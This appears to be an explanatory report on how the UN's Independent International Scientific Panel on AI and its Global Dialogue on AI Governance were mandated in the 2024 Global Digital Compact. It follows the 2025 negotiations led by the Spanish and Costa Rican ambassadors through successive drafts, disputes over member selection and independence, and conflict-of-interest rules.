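# Héctor Gómez Hernández and the Global Digital Compact's mandate for United Nations bodies on AI

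## What the Global Digital Compact promised on artificial intelligence

United Nations member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future. They promised to create two bodies on artificial intelligence (AI): an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the technology, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others would discuss how to govern it. This promise, in paragraphs 56 and 57, is the mandate for all the later work on both bodies. Talks led by ambassadors Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain and Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica later produced almost all the practical rules. The UN General Assembly established both bodies on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325 (United Nations, *Pacto Digital Global*). The Panel's first findings appeared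 in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

### A political commitment

Every UN member state has a seat in the General Assembly. Article 10 of the United Nations Charter allows the Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, but it can usually only "make recommendations" on such matters. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* entry lists the exceptions: the Assembly binds states when it approves the UN's regular budget, elects members of certain other UN organs, or admits, suspends and expels members. It cannot pass a law on AI or order a government to regulate a company.

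Although the Global Digital Compact is not legally binding, the General Assembly can set up its own bodies and pay for them from the regular budget. The Compact's promises on AI could therefore lead to a working institution without any government first ratifying a treaty.

The Pact lists 56 "actions" on development, peace, technology, young people and the reform of global institutions. It has two annexes, the Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations. The fifth of the Compact's five objectives concerns AI. In the official edition, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), states limit the whole Compact to "the non-military domain", so weapons were outside the two AI bodies' remit from the start.

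The UN General Assembly adopted *The Pact for the Future* (2024) by consensus, meaning that no state insisted on a vote, and the catalogue entry for the Pact, resolution 79/1, lists it as "adopted without vote". Before the adoption, at the opening of the summit, Russia proposed an amendment to bar the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion carried by 143 votes to 7 with 15 abstentions, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024).

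The Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future* quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying the Compact included the "first truly universal agreement on the international governance of artificial intelligence". In AAP FactCheck's *No, nations aren't ceding sovereignty by signing UN's Pact for the Future*, law professor Lawrence Gostin called the Pact political and "not a binding treaty". Both descriptions are accurate, but the universal agreement on AI was mostly to hold further talks.

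### Where the two ideas came from

In October 2023 Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, serving in their personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* page. Its December 2023 interim report, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, listed functions that international AI governance should perform, the first of which was to "assess regularly the future directions and implications of AI". Paragraph 55(a) of the Compact has nearly the same words. According to a summary by the consultancy Access Partnership, *Access Alert*, the Advisory Body wanted this task done by an expert body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, but working on a six-month cycle.

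The final report turned these functions into recommendations. The United Nations published it on 19 September 2024, three days before the Assembly adopted the Compact, so its detailed proposals came too late to shape most of the wording, but they show what a fuller design looked like. The Advisory Body wanted a scientific panel to issue an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and special reports when new risks emerged. It also wanted a policy dialogue twice a year, open to governments and other stakeholders, where states could share best practices and voluntarily report serious AI incidents. Its members compared the link between the panel and the dialogue to the one between the IPCC and the UN climate conference, where scientists report their findings before governments negotiate.

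The case for doing this at the UN rested largely on how many countries were absent from other AI initiatives. The Advisory Body examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none, including 48 of the 54 states in the African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group. Every state in the Western group took part in at least one. These figures show a gap in representation, but they are weaker evidence that a UN body would be good at assessing AI.

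### From the zero draft to the final text

Sweden's and Zambia's ambassadors, Anna Karin Eneström and Chola Milambo, led the negotiation of the Compact. They released the first full text, or zero draft, on 1 April 2024, and revisions on 15 May and 26 June, according to Global Radar's *The Global Digital Compact* (2024). Teleanu's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces the zero draft, and the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) is the second revision. Comparing these two drafts with the final text shows how much detail the negotiators removed.

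| | Zero draft, 1 April | Second revision, 26 June | Final text, 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's relation to the UN | "under the auspices of the UN" | "under the auspices of the UN" | "within the United Nations" |
| Panel's reports | Every six months, with early warning as necessary | Every year | No schedule |
| Panel's other work | Shared assessment methods, definitions and taxonomies; academic partnerships | Helping to identify knowledge gaps and emerging issues | Nothing further |
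| Dialogue's frequency | Annual | Annual | No schedule |
| Who takes part in the Dialogue | Experts from civil society, academia, the technical community, companies and government AI safety institutes | Member states, with input from stakeholders | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Link between Panel and Dialogue | None | The Panel's reports would inform the Dialogue | None |
| Money for AI in developing countries | A global fund with a target of 100 million dollars at launch | A global fund with no target | A request for voluntary financing options |

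The description of the UN's role in supporting international AI governance also changed between drafts. The role was "central" in the zero draft, "critical" in the second revision and "important" in the final text. But by the final text, states had also added "shaping" governance to the UN's tasks of enabling and supporting it.

Most of the cuts to the two bodies came in the third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3 silence procedure* (2024), dated 11 July. Eneström and Milambo put it to states under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline. Surasky's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) reports that the objectors included the European Union, the Group of 77 (the bloc of developing countries), the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. States then reopened some paragraphs, including those on AI.

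Most of the third revision's changes to the AI commitments removed precision or scope, though Surasky went too far in complaining that all of them did. The revision also made stakeholders participants in the Dialogue, where the June text had them only sending in views, and added opportunities to the list of things the Panel would assess. The reopened talks changed strikingly little after that. Between July and September, negotiators added "Independent" to the Panel's title and removed a clause under which the Panel's work "could" inform the Dialogue. In a larger change, States asked the Secretary-General to take account of the Advisory Body's proposal for a global AI fund when he drew up financing options.

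### Paragraphs 56 and 57, phrase by phrase

The official edition of the Compact has no paragraph numbers. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has a numbered copy in which the wording of both paragraphs matches the official edition.

In paragraph 56(a), states commit to establish the Panel "within the United Nations". The earlier phrase, "under the auspices of the UN", could have covered a body hosted by another organisation with the UN's approval. "Within" seems to rule that out, although it does not specify which part of the UN would house the Panel.

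"Multidisciplinary" means that computer scientists should not fill all the seats. The Advisory Body's membership, which covered public policy, anthropology and human rights alongside science and technology, is one guide to what the word might mean. The paragraph does not list disciplines or set quotas, so a panel with a handful of social scientists would satisfy it as well as an evenly split one.

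"Balanced geographic representation" answers the complaint about the 118 absent countries. Governments can agree on the phrase without deciding how to allocate seats. Giving each UN regional group equal numbers would produce a different result from allocating seats in proportion to the number of states in each group. It is also unclear whether an Indian researcher at an American university would count towards India or the United States. The Advisory Body had asked for diversity by region and gender, but paragraph 56(a) mentions only geography.

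The Panel's purpose is to promote scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". Impact assessments might cover jobs or the environment, risk assessments might cover misuse or accidents, and opportunity assessments might cover uses of AI that could improve health care or farming. The Compact's paragraph on the Panel sets no order of priority among the three, and it does not give the Panel the job of recommending what governments should do.

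The Panel must draw on "existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks", which suggests a body that gathers and weighs other people's research. The Advisory Body took the same view. Its panel would not necessarily do its own research, and would build on work such as the scientific report on advanced AI that the United Kingdom commissioned. The Compact's wording may also have reassured governments that already had such projects and did not want a rival.

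In paragraph 56(b), states promise to hold the Dialogue "in the margins of" existing relevant UN conferences and meetings. This means meeting alongside an event that delegates are already attending, which saves money and travel and avoids adding another large conference to the calendar. It also makes the Dialogue's timing and location depend on the host event. The June draft used "could" and named the ITU's AI for Good summit as a possible host. The final text uses "will" and names no host. It also drops the word "annual", so a single meeting would have satisfied the wording of the commitment.

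In paragraph 57, states ask the President of the General Assembly to appoint co-facilitators for the negotiation during the seventy-ninth session, which ran from September 2024 to September 2025. Co-facilitators are ambassadors who consult the other governments and draft a text that all of them can accept. One had to come from a developed country and one from a developing country, a condition missing from the June text. Sweden and Zambia had been such a pair, and states required the same pairing for the later review of the Compact. The pairing gives each broad camp someone to approach, but it cannot represent divisions within the camps, such as the clashes Surasky described within the Group of 77 during the 2024 talks. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* records the choice of Spain and Costa Rica.

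The co-facilitators had to work through "an intergovernmental process and consultations with other relevant stakeholders", so governments would negotiate and companies, researchers and campaigners would be consulted. The extent of such consultation was already in dispute. At an event hosted by the Carnegie Council just before the summit, Eneström called the Compact's own negotiation "truly inclusive" and recalled sessions with 500 to 700 participants in which civil society and companies took part on an equal footing with states. Surasky thought outside participation had been very limited, and noted that the July text reached the public only through a leak. Both accounts may be accurate, with wide consultation early on and closed bargaining near the end.

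### What the mandate left open

Paragraph 57 calls for "terms of reference and modalities". These differ from the mandate in ways that matter for everything Gómez Hernández and Chan Valverde later did. A mandate is a decision to create a body, with authority for someone to design it. Terms of reference define what the body is for and what it may do. Modalities cover who sits on it, how it meets and to whom it reports. Eneström openly acknowledged the deferral, saying that AI governance would go to the General Assembly "for further discussions and decisions".

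The Compact had already settled that there would be a Panel and a Dialogue, and that both would sit within the UN, so the two ambassadors could not reopen those questions. They also had to work from the broad descriptions in paragraph 56, and the Assembly had to adopt the result. The Compact set a deadline for appointing the ambassadors but not for the adoption.

The Compact left nearly everything else about the Panel undecided. The Advisory Body had suggested a panel of 30 to 50 members, some nominated by governments and others self-nominated, with an initial life of three to five years. The Compact specifies none of these. The Advisory Body also wanted a new AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the panel, with help from agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO. In the Compact, states asked for a proposal for a digital coordination office but did not connect it to the Panel. They also did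 not say who would pay for the Panel. The financing options in paragraph 63 are for building AI capacity, mainly in developing countries, and do not mention the Panel's costs. The source of funding mattered because all UN members must contribute to the regular budget, while voluntary funding depends on which donors come forward.

The Compact also left open what the two bodies would produce and how they would relate to each other. Without the clause linking them, the Panel might present its findings to the Dialogue or report only to the Assembly. The June draft had asked for rules on the "composition, functioning and review" of both bodies, but the final version refers to their "establishment and functioning", so the mandate no longer included a later review of them. The high-level review of the whole Compact remained, due at the Assembly's eighty-second session.

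States agreed on the word "independent" without defining what the Panel should be independent of, which postponed an argument over whether it meant governments, AI companies, the UN's own officials, or all of them. In the zero draft and the June revision, the word described the assessments the Panel would carry out. In July it described the Panel itself, and in September it became part of the Panel's name. The Advisory Body had been more specific, asking that its proposed panel operate independently "particularly in relation to its findings and conclusions". On that view, governments could nominate members as long as they did not interfere with the conclusions. A stricter view would also keep governments out of the selection.

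Both views fit paragraph 56(a), and the difference between them became clear as soon as someone had to write rules. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a 2025 text that included a new assembly of states, the "Plenary on AI". It would have elected ten members, nominated by governments, of an "Independent Appointment Committee". It would also have received progress reports from the Panel twice a year, discussed the Panel's work and given it "input". A government that wanted oversight of the experts could call this arrangement independent because the scientists would still write the assessments, while one that feared political pressure on them could object that it was not independent.

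## The appointment and how the two ambassadors framed their task

Héctor Gómez Hernández became Spain's permanent representative (its ambassador) to the United Nations in December 2023. Career diplomats usually hold that post, but he had been a Socialist member of the Spanish parliament and, in 2023, minister for industry. Maritza Chan Valverde held the same post for Costa Rica, which belongs to the Group of 77. The two ambassadors signed their letters on the AI talks together, and nothing in the letters separates his ideas from hers.

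Philémon Yang, the President of the General Assembly, appointed the two ambassadors on 8 November 2024. The Compact required one to come from a richer country and one from a developing country, which was already close to normal practice. The United Nations' *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes in the 79th session* lists two names for every process, and most pairs join a richer country with a developing one, such as Finland with Malaysia for a conference on the Rohingya and Slovenia with Egypt for a review of peacebuilding.

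Yang's instructions were short, at least as the two ambassadors reported them. In a letter to all governments on 2 December, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2024) wrote that he wanted them to cooperate closely with governments and to secure the "meaningful engagement" of everyone else with a stake in the subject. Both instructions concern how to run the talks and leave the design of the Panel open. Co-facilitators elsewhere in the UN start with similarly brief instructions. IISD's *Co-facilitators for HLPF Ministerial Declaration Appointed* reports that Bob Rae, president of the UN's Economic and Social Council, wanted "an open and transparent consultative process" when he appointed two for a declaration on sustainable development.

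The Compact had set no date for adopting the rules, but the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025) said that the Assembly would consider them during its seventy-ninth session. The ministry also wrote that the two countries would lead negotiations "to develop international governance of AI", a grander description of the job than the ambassadors gave in their own letters.

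### What a co-facilitator can and cannot do

A co-facilitator has to serve all the governments involved, while a negotiator speaks for one and tries to move the text towards its position. Spain and Costa Rica had their own interests, but the European Union and the Group of 77 made statements in the talks, so the two ambassadors could leave the bargaining to their blocs and look for wording that everyone would accept.

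A co-facilitator also lacks an author's freedom. In a letter of 4 June 2025, the ambassadors explained that they had prepared the second revised draft using member states' edits and "bridging proposals" on points where states disagreed (United Nations, 2025). A bridging proposal is compromise wording, usually from the chair, and may contain something that no government has asked for. It stays in the text only if governments on both sides prefer it to having no agreement.

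If either ambassador had argued from the chair for a powerful Panel, governments that wanted a weak one would have had reason to distrust the next draft, making the job harder. Gómez Hernández did argue publicly for the UN's role in AI, but he did so in interviews.

Even so, the position carries considerable influence. Delegations prepare answers to the questions they receive, so a subject left out of those questions isn't discussed until someone raises it. The calendar determines how long officials in each capital have to study a text, which matters most for small missions with few specialists. The drafting probably matters more than the questions or the calendar, because a government has to work to remove a sentence it dislikes and find allies to add one it wants.

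The ambassadors could not decide anything themselves. They were preparing rules "for adoption by the General Assembly", as Digital Watch noted at the time of the appointment. At the first meeting Japan's deputy ambassador, Mikanagi (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MIKANAGI Tomohiro, Deputy Permanent Representative of Japan*, insisted that states settle the mandate and length of both bodies by consensus, which would let any determined government hold up the text. The ambassadors did have influence over the calendar. On 17 July 2025, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put their fourth revised draft under a silence procedure, which gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. An objection from any one of them would have broken the silence.

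### Ten questions

The ambassadors began cautiously. Much of their December letter was copied from the two promises in paragraph 56, without interpretation, and the rest invited governments to give "general statements" at a meeting on 17 January 2025, ten weeks after the appointment.

The statements that day were general. The Group of 77 (2025) spoke mostly about the digital divide and sustainable development, and wanted the Dialogue to have "a strong intergovernmental foundation". Mikanagi was more specific. He wanted Panel members to be independent of governments and the UN Secretariat, and the Dialogue to take place alongside an existing forum open to many kinds of participant, such as the Internet Governance Forum.

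On 29 January the ambassadors asked for something more exact. In a letter that the United Nations (2025) published, they set out ten guiding questions for the next meeting. Four were about the Panel:

- what its mandate should be
- its size, composition and governance structure
- how to nominate and select its members
- what types of impact, risk and opportunity assessments it should deliver, and how often

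Another four covered the Dialogue's mandate, its outcomes, its format and the involvement of governments and stakeholders. In the last two, the ambassadors asked how the Panel and the Dialogue should relate to each other, and how both could draw on existing UN initiatives and get coordinated support from the UN system.

These questions follow the mandate closely and keep to the Compact's three kinds of assessment. The ambassadors' question about the relationship between the two bodies also gave governments a chance to restore the link that negotiators had cut in 2024.

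The ambassadors did not ask who would pay for either body, how long the Panel should last, or what "independent" meant in its name. Delegations could raise these subjects under "governance structure", and some did, but they argued about independence indirectly, through proposals on who would choose the experts.

The question about the Dialogue's outcomes also presupposed that it should achieve some. Five governments replied in the Permanent Mission of Sweden to the UN's *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations on the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2025) that they opposed any negotiated outcome, while the Group of 77 (2025) wanted policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks.

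### The calendar

The January letter also contained a timetable up to 24 April. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page records what happened afterwards. A "reading" in the table is a session in which delegations go through a draft and propose changes.

| Date in 2025 | Step | In the January timetable? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | First consultation with governments | Already held |
| 18 February | Consultation with stakeholders | Yes |
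| 19 February | Second consultation with governments | Yes |
| 28 February | Elements paper | Yes |
| 14 March | Third consultation with governments, on the elements paper | Yes |
| 19 March | Zero draft | Yes |
| 1, 11 and 24 April | First three readings of the zero draft | Yes |
| 2 April | Information session with stakeholders | No |
| 2 and 12 May | Fourth and fifth readings of the zero draft | No |
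| 15 May | First revision, with readings on 20, 27 and 28 May | No |
| 4 June | Second revision, with a consultation on 11 June | No |
| 24 June | Third revision | No |
| 17 July | Fourth revision | No |

The ambassadors kept every date they had announced. They had left the later dates open, so the extra readings did not break any deadline. Still, five readings of one draft suggest that agreement was hard to reach.

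The early stages were quick. Governments could send written comments until 21 February, a week before the elements paper came out. The zero draft followed just five days after the 14 March meeting on that paper. A bloc that needs 134 countries to agree on a common position would have struggled to react to anything new in that time.

### Stakeholders, Paris and Geneva

Companies, researchers and campaigners had their own meeting on 18 February, the day before governments met. The ambassadors put the same ten questions to them in an invitation of 31 January (United Nations, 2025). The meeting was online and lasted three hours, while governments had six hours in a UN chamber. Each speaker had three minutes, with limits "mechanically enforced", so at most about sixty could speak.

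The format let people take part without travelling to New York, and they could speak for themselves or for organisations. But three minutes was very little time for ten questions about two institutions. Laura O'Brien, who delivered the *Oral Statement* (2025) of the digital rights group Access Now, kept to four points "for reasons of length" and referred the ambassadors to a written submission. CCIA (2025), an association of computer, internet and telecommunications companies, also sent a speaker, who endorsed remarks by others on the call.

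The ambassadors gave the two meetings different weight. In the cover letter to the elements paper, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) wrote that they had based the paper on member states' contributions while "considering" the stakeholder consultation. This fits paragraph 57, but it also means a proposal from a company or campaign group probably needed a government to take it up.

A week before these meetings, both ambassadors attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, a gathering of governments, companies and civil society on 10 and 11 February. According to *Ambassador Héctor Gómez participates in the Artificial Intelligence Summit in Paris* (Spanish Foreign Ministry, 2025), Gómez Hernández held meetings there to collect information for the UN project and joined a workshop on global AI governance. The delegation then went to Geneva, where it took part in briefings for national delegates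 and then for UN agencies, together with Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the head of the UN's digital technology office.

Several of the agencies already ran AI programmes or conferences, and the new bodies might depend on them for staff and venues or compete with them for attention. Two weeks later the elements paper proposed UN secretariats for the Panel and the Dialogue "in coordination with UN agencies", and suggested holding the Dialogue in both New York and Geneva. The Geneva visit may have contributed to these proposals, but governments were pushing in a similar direction. In the *Statement by Baltic States during 2nd consultation of the intergovernmental process* (Latvia's Foreign Ministry, 2025), three countries warned against duplicating existing initiatives and named the ITU's AI for Good summit among the events that could host the Dialogue.

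### The elements paper against paragraph 56

Negotiators use an elements paper to test ideas before anyone has to defend exact wording. The ambassadors told governments that theirs contained only points of "broad convergence" and that nobody should read it as a proposal for negotiated language. Such disclaimers are common. IISD's *Member States Exchange Views on ECOSOC HLPF Review Draft Elements Paper* describes another UN process in which the co-facilitators offered a two-page outline of headings and general topics "without prejudging forthcoming negotiations". Many points in the AI paper, by contrast, were full sentences about what the Panel "should" or "will" do, which a drafter could move into a resolution with little change.

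In the introduction to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities for the establishment* (2025), the ambassadors wrote that the Assembly had mandated a Panel to carry out "impact, risk, opportunity and capability assessments". Paragraph 56, as the Assembly adopted it, lists only the first three. The addition may be a slip, since the ambassadors had quoted the paragraph correctly in December and repeated its three kinds of assessment correctly further down the same page. But "capabilities" appears again in their list of the Panel's regular work, along with horizon scanning (looking ahead for important developments), early warnings about fast-moving technologies, and "targeted research on capacity-building gaps".

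An assessment of capabilities covers what AI systems can do, while the Compact's three kinds of assessment cover what may follow when people use them. Judging a risk is hard without knowing what a system can do, so the addition could merely state a step that paragraph 56 implies. It could also give the Panel a separate job of measuring AI systems, for which it might need access to companies' models. On 19 February the Group of 77 had asked for surveys of current AI capabilities and annual reports on them, and the Nordic countries had wanted the Panel to promote "a common understanding of AI capabilities".

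Horizon scanning has a basis in paragraph 55(a) of the Compact, which commits states to assessing the future directions of AI. The Group of 77 had also asked the Panel to identify emerging trends and breakthroughs. Early warnings had less support. The phrase does not appear in the statements by the Group of 77, Japan, the Nordic countries or the Baltic states, although the Group of 77 wanted work on the risks of emerging systems and the Nordic countries wanted extra assessments when necessary. Including early warnings also reversed states' decision to cut them from the Compact less than a year before.

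The research function departs furthest from paragraph 56, which describes a Panel "drawing on existing" initiatives and research networks. The Group of 77 wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly for developing countries. The ambassadors accepted part of this, limiting the studies to gaps in capacity-building. None of the other three statements contains a similar request, and the Baltic warning about duplication counts against commissioning studies.

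The elements paper was therefore a fair record of what governments had requested, although early warnings were the weakest item. It went beyond the mandate because governments had requested more than paragraph 56 gave them. This was not improper, since the Assembly had written the mandate and could add to it. The paper's introduction is harder to defend, because a delegate who relied on it would have mistaken a new proposal for something the Assembly had already agreed.

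The final mandate dropped both "capabilities" and original research. The ambassadors had kept "capabilities" in the zero draft, which Morse (2025) quotes in an Oxford white paper, but the final wording in Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* has only opportunities, risks and impacts, and limits the Panel to existing research. In the European Union's *EU Statement* to the Panel's co-chairs, European diplomats later also described its mandate as analysing existing research and not producing its own.

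### How much convergence there was

Some of the ambassadors' claims of agreement were well founded. The Group of 77, the Nordic countries and the Baltic states all wanted the Panel's findings to feed into the Dialogue, so the link between the two bodies had wide support. The Group of 77 and the Nordic countries also both favoured annual reports. The ambassadors left gaps on harder matters. They had asked about the Panel's size, but the paper does not specify one, and it does not cover funding.

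The claim was much weaker for the choice of experts. The ambassadors proposed open nominations under a "selection committee". Nine days earlier, the Group of 77 had asked for a structure like the IPCC's, with government representatives in a plenary, a bureau elected by member states, and independent scientists in working groups. Japan wanted Panel members to be independent of governments altogether. A selection committee might have been a reasonable compromise between these positions, especially as the ambassadors did not specify who would appoint it, but governments had not converged on it.

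On 14 March the Group of 77 (2025) called the paper "a good foundation" but objected to much of the structure it proposed. The Group "strongly" rejected the selection committee. It saw no need for the high-level review to cover either body, and thought it too early to require the Panel to publish its reports before the Dialogue met. It also opposed combining the Dialogue with existing meetings, which it feared would reduce the Dialogue to coordinating other people's work.

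The Group of 77 had proposed separate tracks in the Dialogue for governments and for other participants. Among other objections, it rejected the ambassadors' description of the tracks as "connected" because it wanted governments to lead the policy discussions and had not yet decided how often the two tracks should meet.

In the weeks before the zero draft, the Group of 77, the largest bloc at the UN, was more worried about who would control the Panel than about how much it would study. The group did not object to capability assessments, horizon scanning, early warnings or targeted research.

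## How successive drafts settled the open questions

Gómez Hernández and Chan Valverde issued their zero draft on 19 March 2025 and revised it five times before the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August. The Panel's size stayed at 40 from May onwards, but the ambassadors kept changing the method for choosing its members and the result they expected from the Dialogue. The table tracks these two disputes, the rule on conflicts of interest and the limits on the Panel's subject matter through revision 4 to the adopted text.

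| Text (2025) | Choice of members | Conflicts of interest | Panel's subject | Result of the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Candidates "shall" disclose interests | "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" | Co-Chairs' summary |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Appointment committee of 20 chooses 40 members | Not covered in CADE's summary | Existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts | Declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
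| Revision 2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" of 40; Assembly appoints | "Encourages" disclosure | Same, noting the Compact's "non-military domain" | "Substantive chapter" in the high-level review |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Same, with at most two members per nationality | "Requires" disclosure | Same, with military AI expressly excluded | Separate Assembly resolution |
| Revision 4, 17 July | No mention of state nominations; at most two members per affiliation | "Requires" disclosure | Same, with the exclusion covering both bodies' activities | Negotiated declaration |
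| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | State nominations restored; at most two members per nationality or affiliation | "Requires" disclosure | Same | "Common understandings" |

### From two committees to one panel

The zero draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce reproduced paragraph by paragraph in its response (ICC, 2025), divided the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, which would define the research areas and oversee everything the Panel published. The Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats shared equally among the UN's regional groups, to "contribute" to that work. The ambassadors probably proposed appointed scientists to satisfy governments that feared political interference, and elected members to satisfy the Group of 77, which had asked for a structure like the IPCC's.

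Civil society groups thought the elected committee gave governments too much power. In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven organisations and three individual experts complained that nobody had defined the weight of the Advisory Committee's contribution, so it might "mediate or neutralise" the Panel's findings. They wanted safeguards against both "corporate capture" and state dominance. The business group ICC liked the small Expert Committee, which it thought could keep up with the technology, but wanted scientists from private companies on the Panel because many advances in AI come from industry.

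In revision 1 the ambassadors merged the committees into one panel of 40, whose members the Independent Appointment Committee would choose. The Secretary-General would have appointed ten members of the Appointment Committee, and states would have elected the other ten through the Plenary on AI.

Less than three weeks later, the ambassadors removed both the committee and the Plenary in revision 2 (CADE, *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). Instead, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Every later text kept this basic method.

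Few were pleased with revision 2. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary from a human rights organisation, called it "a clear regression" and warned against "a purely state-led selection process". That was an overstatement, since the Secretary-General would run the call for nominations and consider those from non-governmental sources as well as governments. The commentary also reported that the Group of 77 could not support the draft, because the group wanted member states to have the leading role.

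### Independent of whom?

The word "independent" had remained undefined since the Compact. Tony Oweke had represented the developing countries' bloc in AI negotiations at the UN. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he wrote that governments wanted the Panel to be free from undue influence by states, companies and the UN itself, but that only independence from states was contentious.

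According to Gómez Hernández, the Group of 77 wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. The Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Both positions had merit, since governments may ignore a report they had no part in shaping, but scientists who answer to governments may soften unwelcome findings. The IPCC illustrates both points. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which gives the summaries political weight but also lets governments dilute them.

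The Group of 77 lost the Plenary but kept a weaker way for governments to respond to the Panel's work. Under resolution 79/325, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Panel's Co-Chairs report to the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". Governments can comment there but cannot approve or amend a report.

The wording on state nominations changed more erratically. In revisions 2 and 3, the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states and others. The ambassadors removed that phrase from revision 4 and asked him to take account of candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development". The adopted text keeps this wording and restores "due consideration" for state nominations, though that does not oblige him to accept any of them. Iran still complained after the adoption that states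 had lost their central role in nominations, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the meeting.

The ambassadors also changed the cap on members, allowing no more than two people of the same nationality in revision 3 and no more than two with the same affiliation (employer or institution) in revision 4. States put both limits into the resolution. They stop a country with many AI researchers, or a single company or university, from filling the Panel. For example, the United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse under Ethiopia, but he leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, so he would count towards the limits for both Ethiopia and Microsoft.

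The United Kingdom worried that governments would treat a maximum of two as an entitlement. Its representative told the Assembly that the limit was "solely to uphold geographic balance" and gave no delegation a role in designating members. But Iran argued that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of member states". Neither interpretation is in the resolution. Governments may nominate people, the Secretary-General draws up the list, and the Assembly appoints the members.

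There was wide agreement that the panel should be independent of companies, but the rules to ensure this are rather weak. The affiliation cap applies to each company separately and not to the industry as a whole, so a panel with two people from each of twenty companies would satisfy it. In practice the numbers are much lower. Oweke counted that four of the 40 members had their main jobs at large American technology companies.

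In revision 3, the ambassadors barred UN employees from Panel membership. They had already stopped naming the agencies that would support the Panel. The zero draft named the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the ITU and UNESCO, but from revision 2 onwards the Secretary-General could draw on the whole UN system. Oweke explained that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and that governments were unwilling to give the job to the digital office. That office seems to have got the job anyway. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) place the Panel's secretariat there and recommend a firewall between its staff and the scientific work. The resolution permits this placement because it lets the Secretary-General choose the "appropriate Secretariat support".

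### The conflict-of-interest rule and its tests

The disclosure requirement in revision 3 was partly a return to the zero draft, which required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated. The civil society letter of April asked for disclosure to continue after appointment. The ambassadors added continuing disclosure in revision 2, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* of 4 June, but only "encouraged" candidates to provide it. Three weeks later, in revision 3, they made it compulsory and deleted a phrase covering "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, leaving "all conflicts of interest".

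Paragraph 2 of the resolution requires candidates to declare their interests and, if appointed, to keep doing so. It does not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it does not say who should assess them or which interests would disqualify a candidate or make a member withdraw from part of the work. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a plenary of member states decides such rules. States had dropped the Plenary on AI without giving this task to another body, which left it to the Panel and the UN.

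Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly appointed the AI panel's first members in February 2026 because of the expert Russia had nominated, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Ukraine's representative said that this person had close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", and raised a potential conflict of interest.

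The objection was reasonable, but the resolution provided no way to settle it. Ukraine's representative relied on "available information", and even a complete declaration from the expert would not have determined whether a post at a state bank was acceptable. The Assembly also voted on the list as a whole, so a government with doubts about one person could abstain or vote against all 40. The appointment went ahead.

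Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology the Panel assesses. According to Byline Times, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

That acknowledgement does not establish a breach of the resolution. Paragraph 2 requires members to disclose their conflicts, not to be free of them, and it applies only to individuals. Ties through the Panel's funding fall under paragraph 11, which requires voluntary contributions to be public but sets no test for who may give or on what conditions. The UN could therefore follow both paragraphs and still have a panel that many people would hesitate to call independent.

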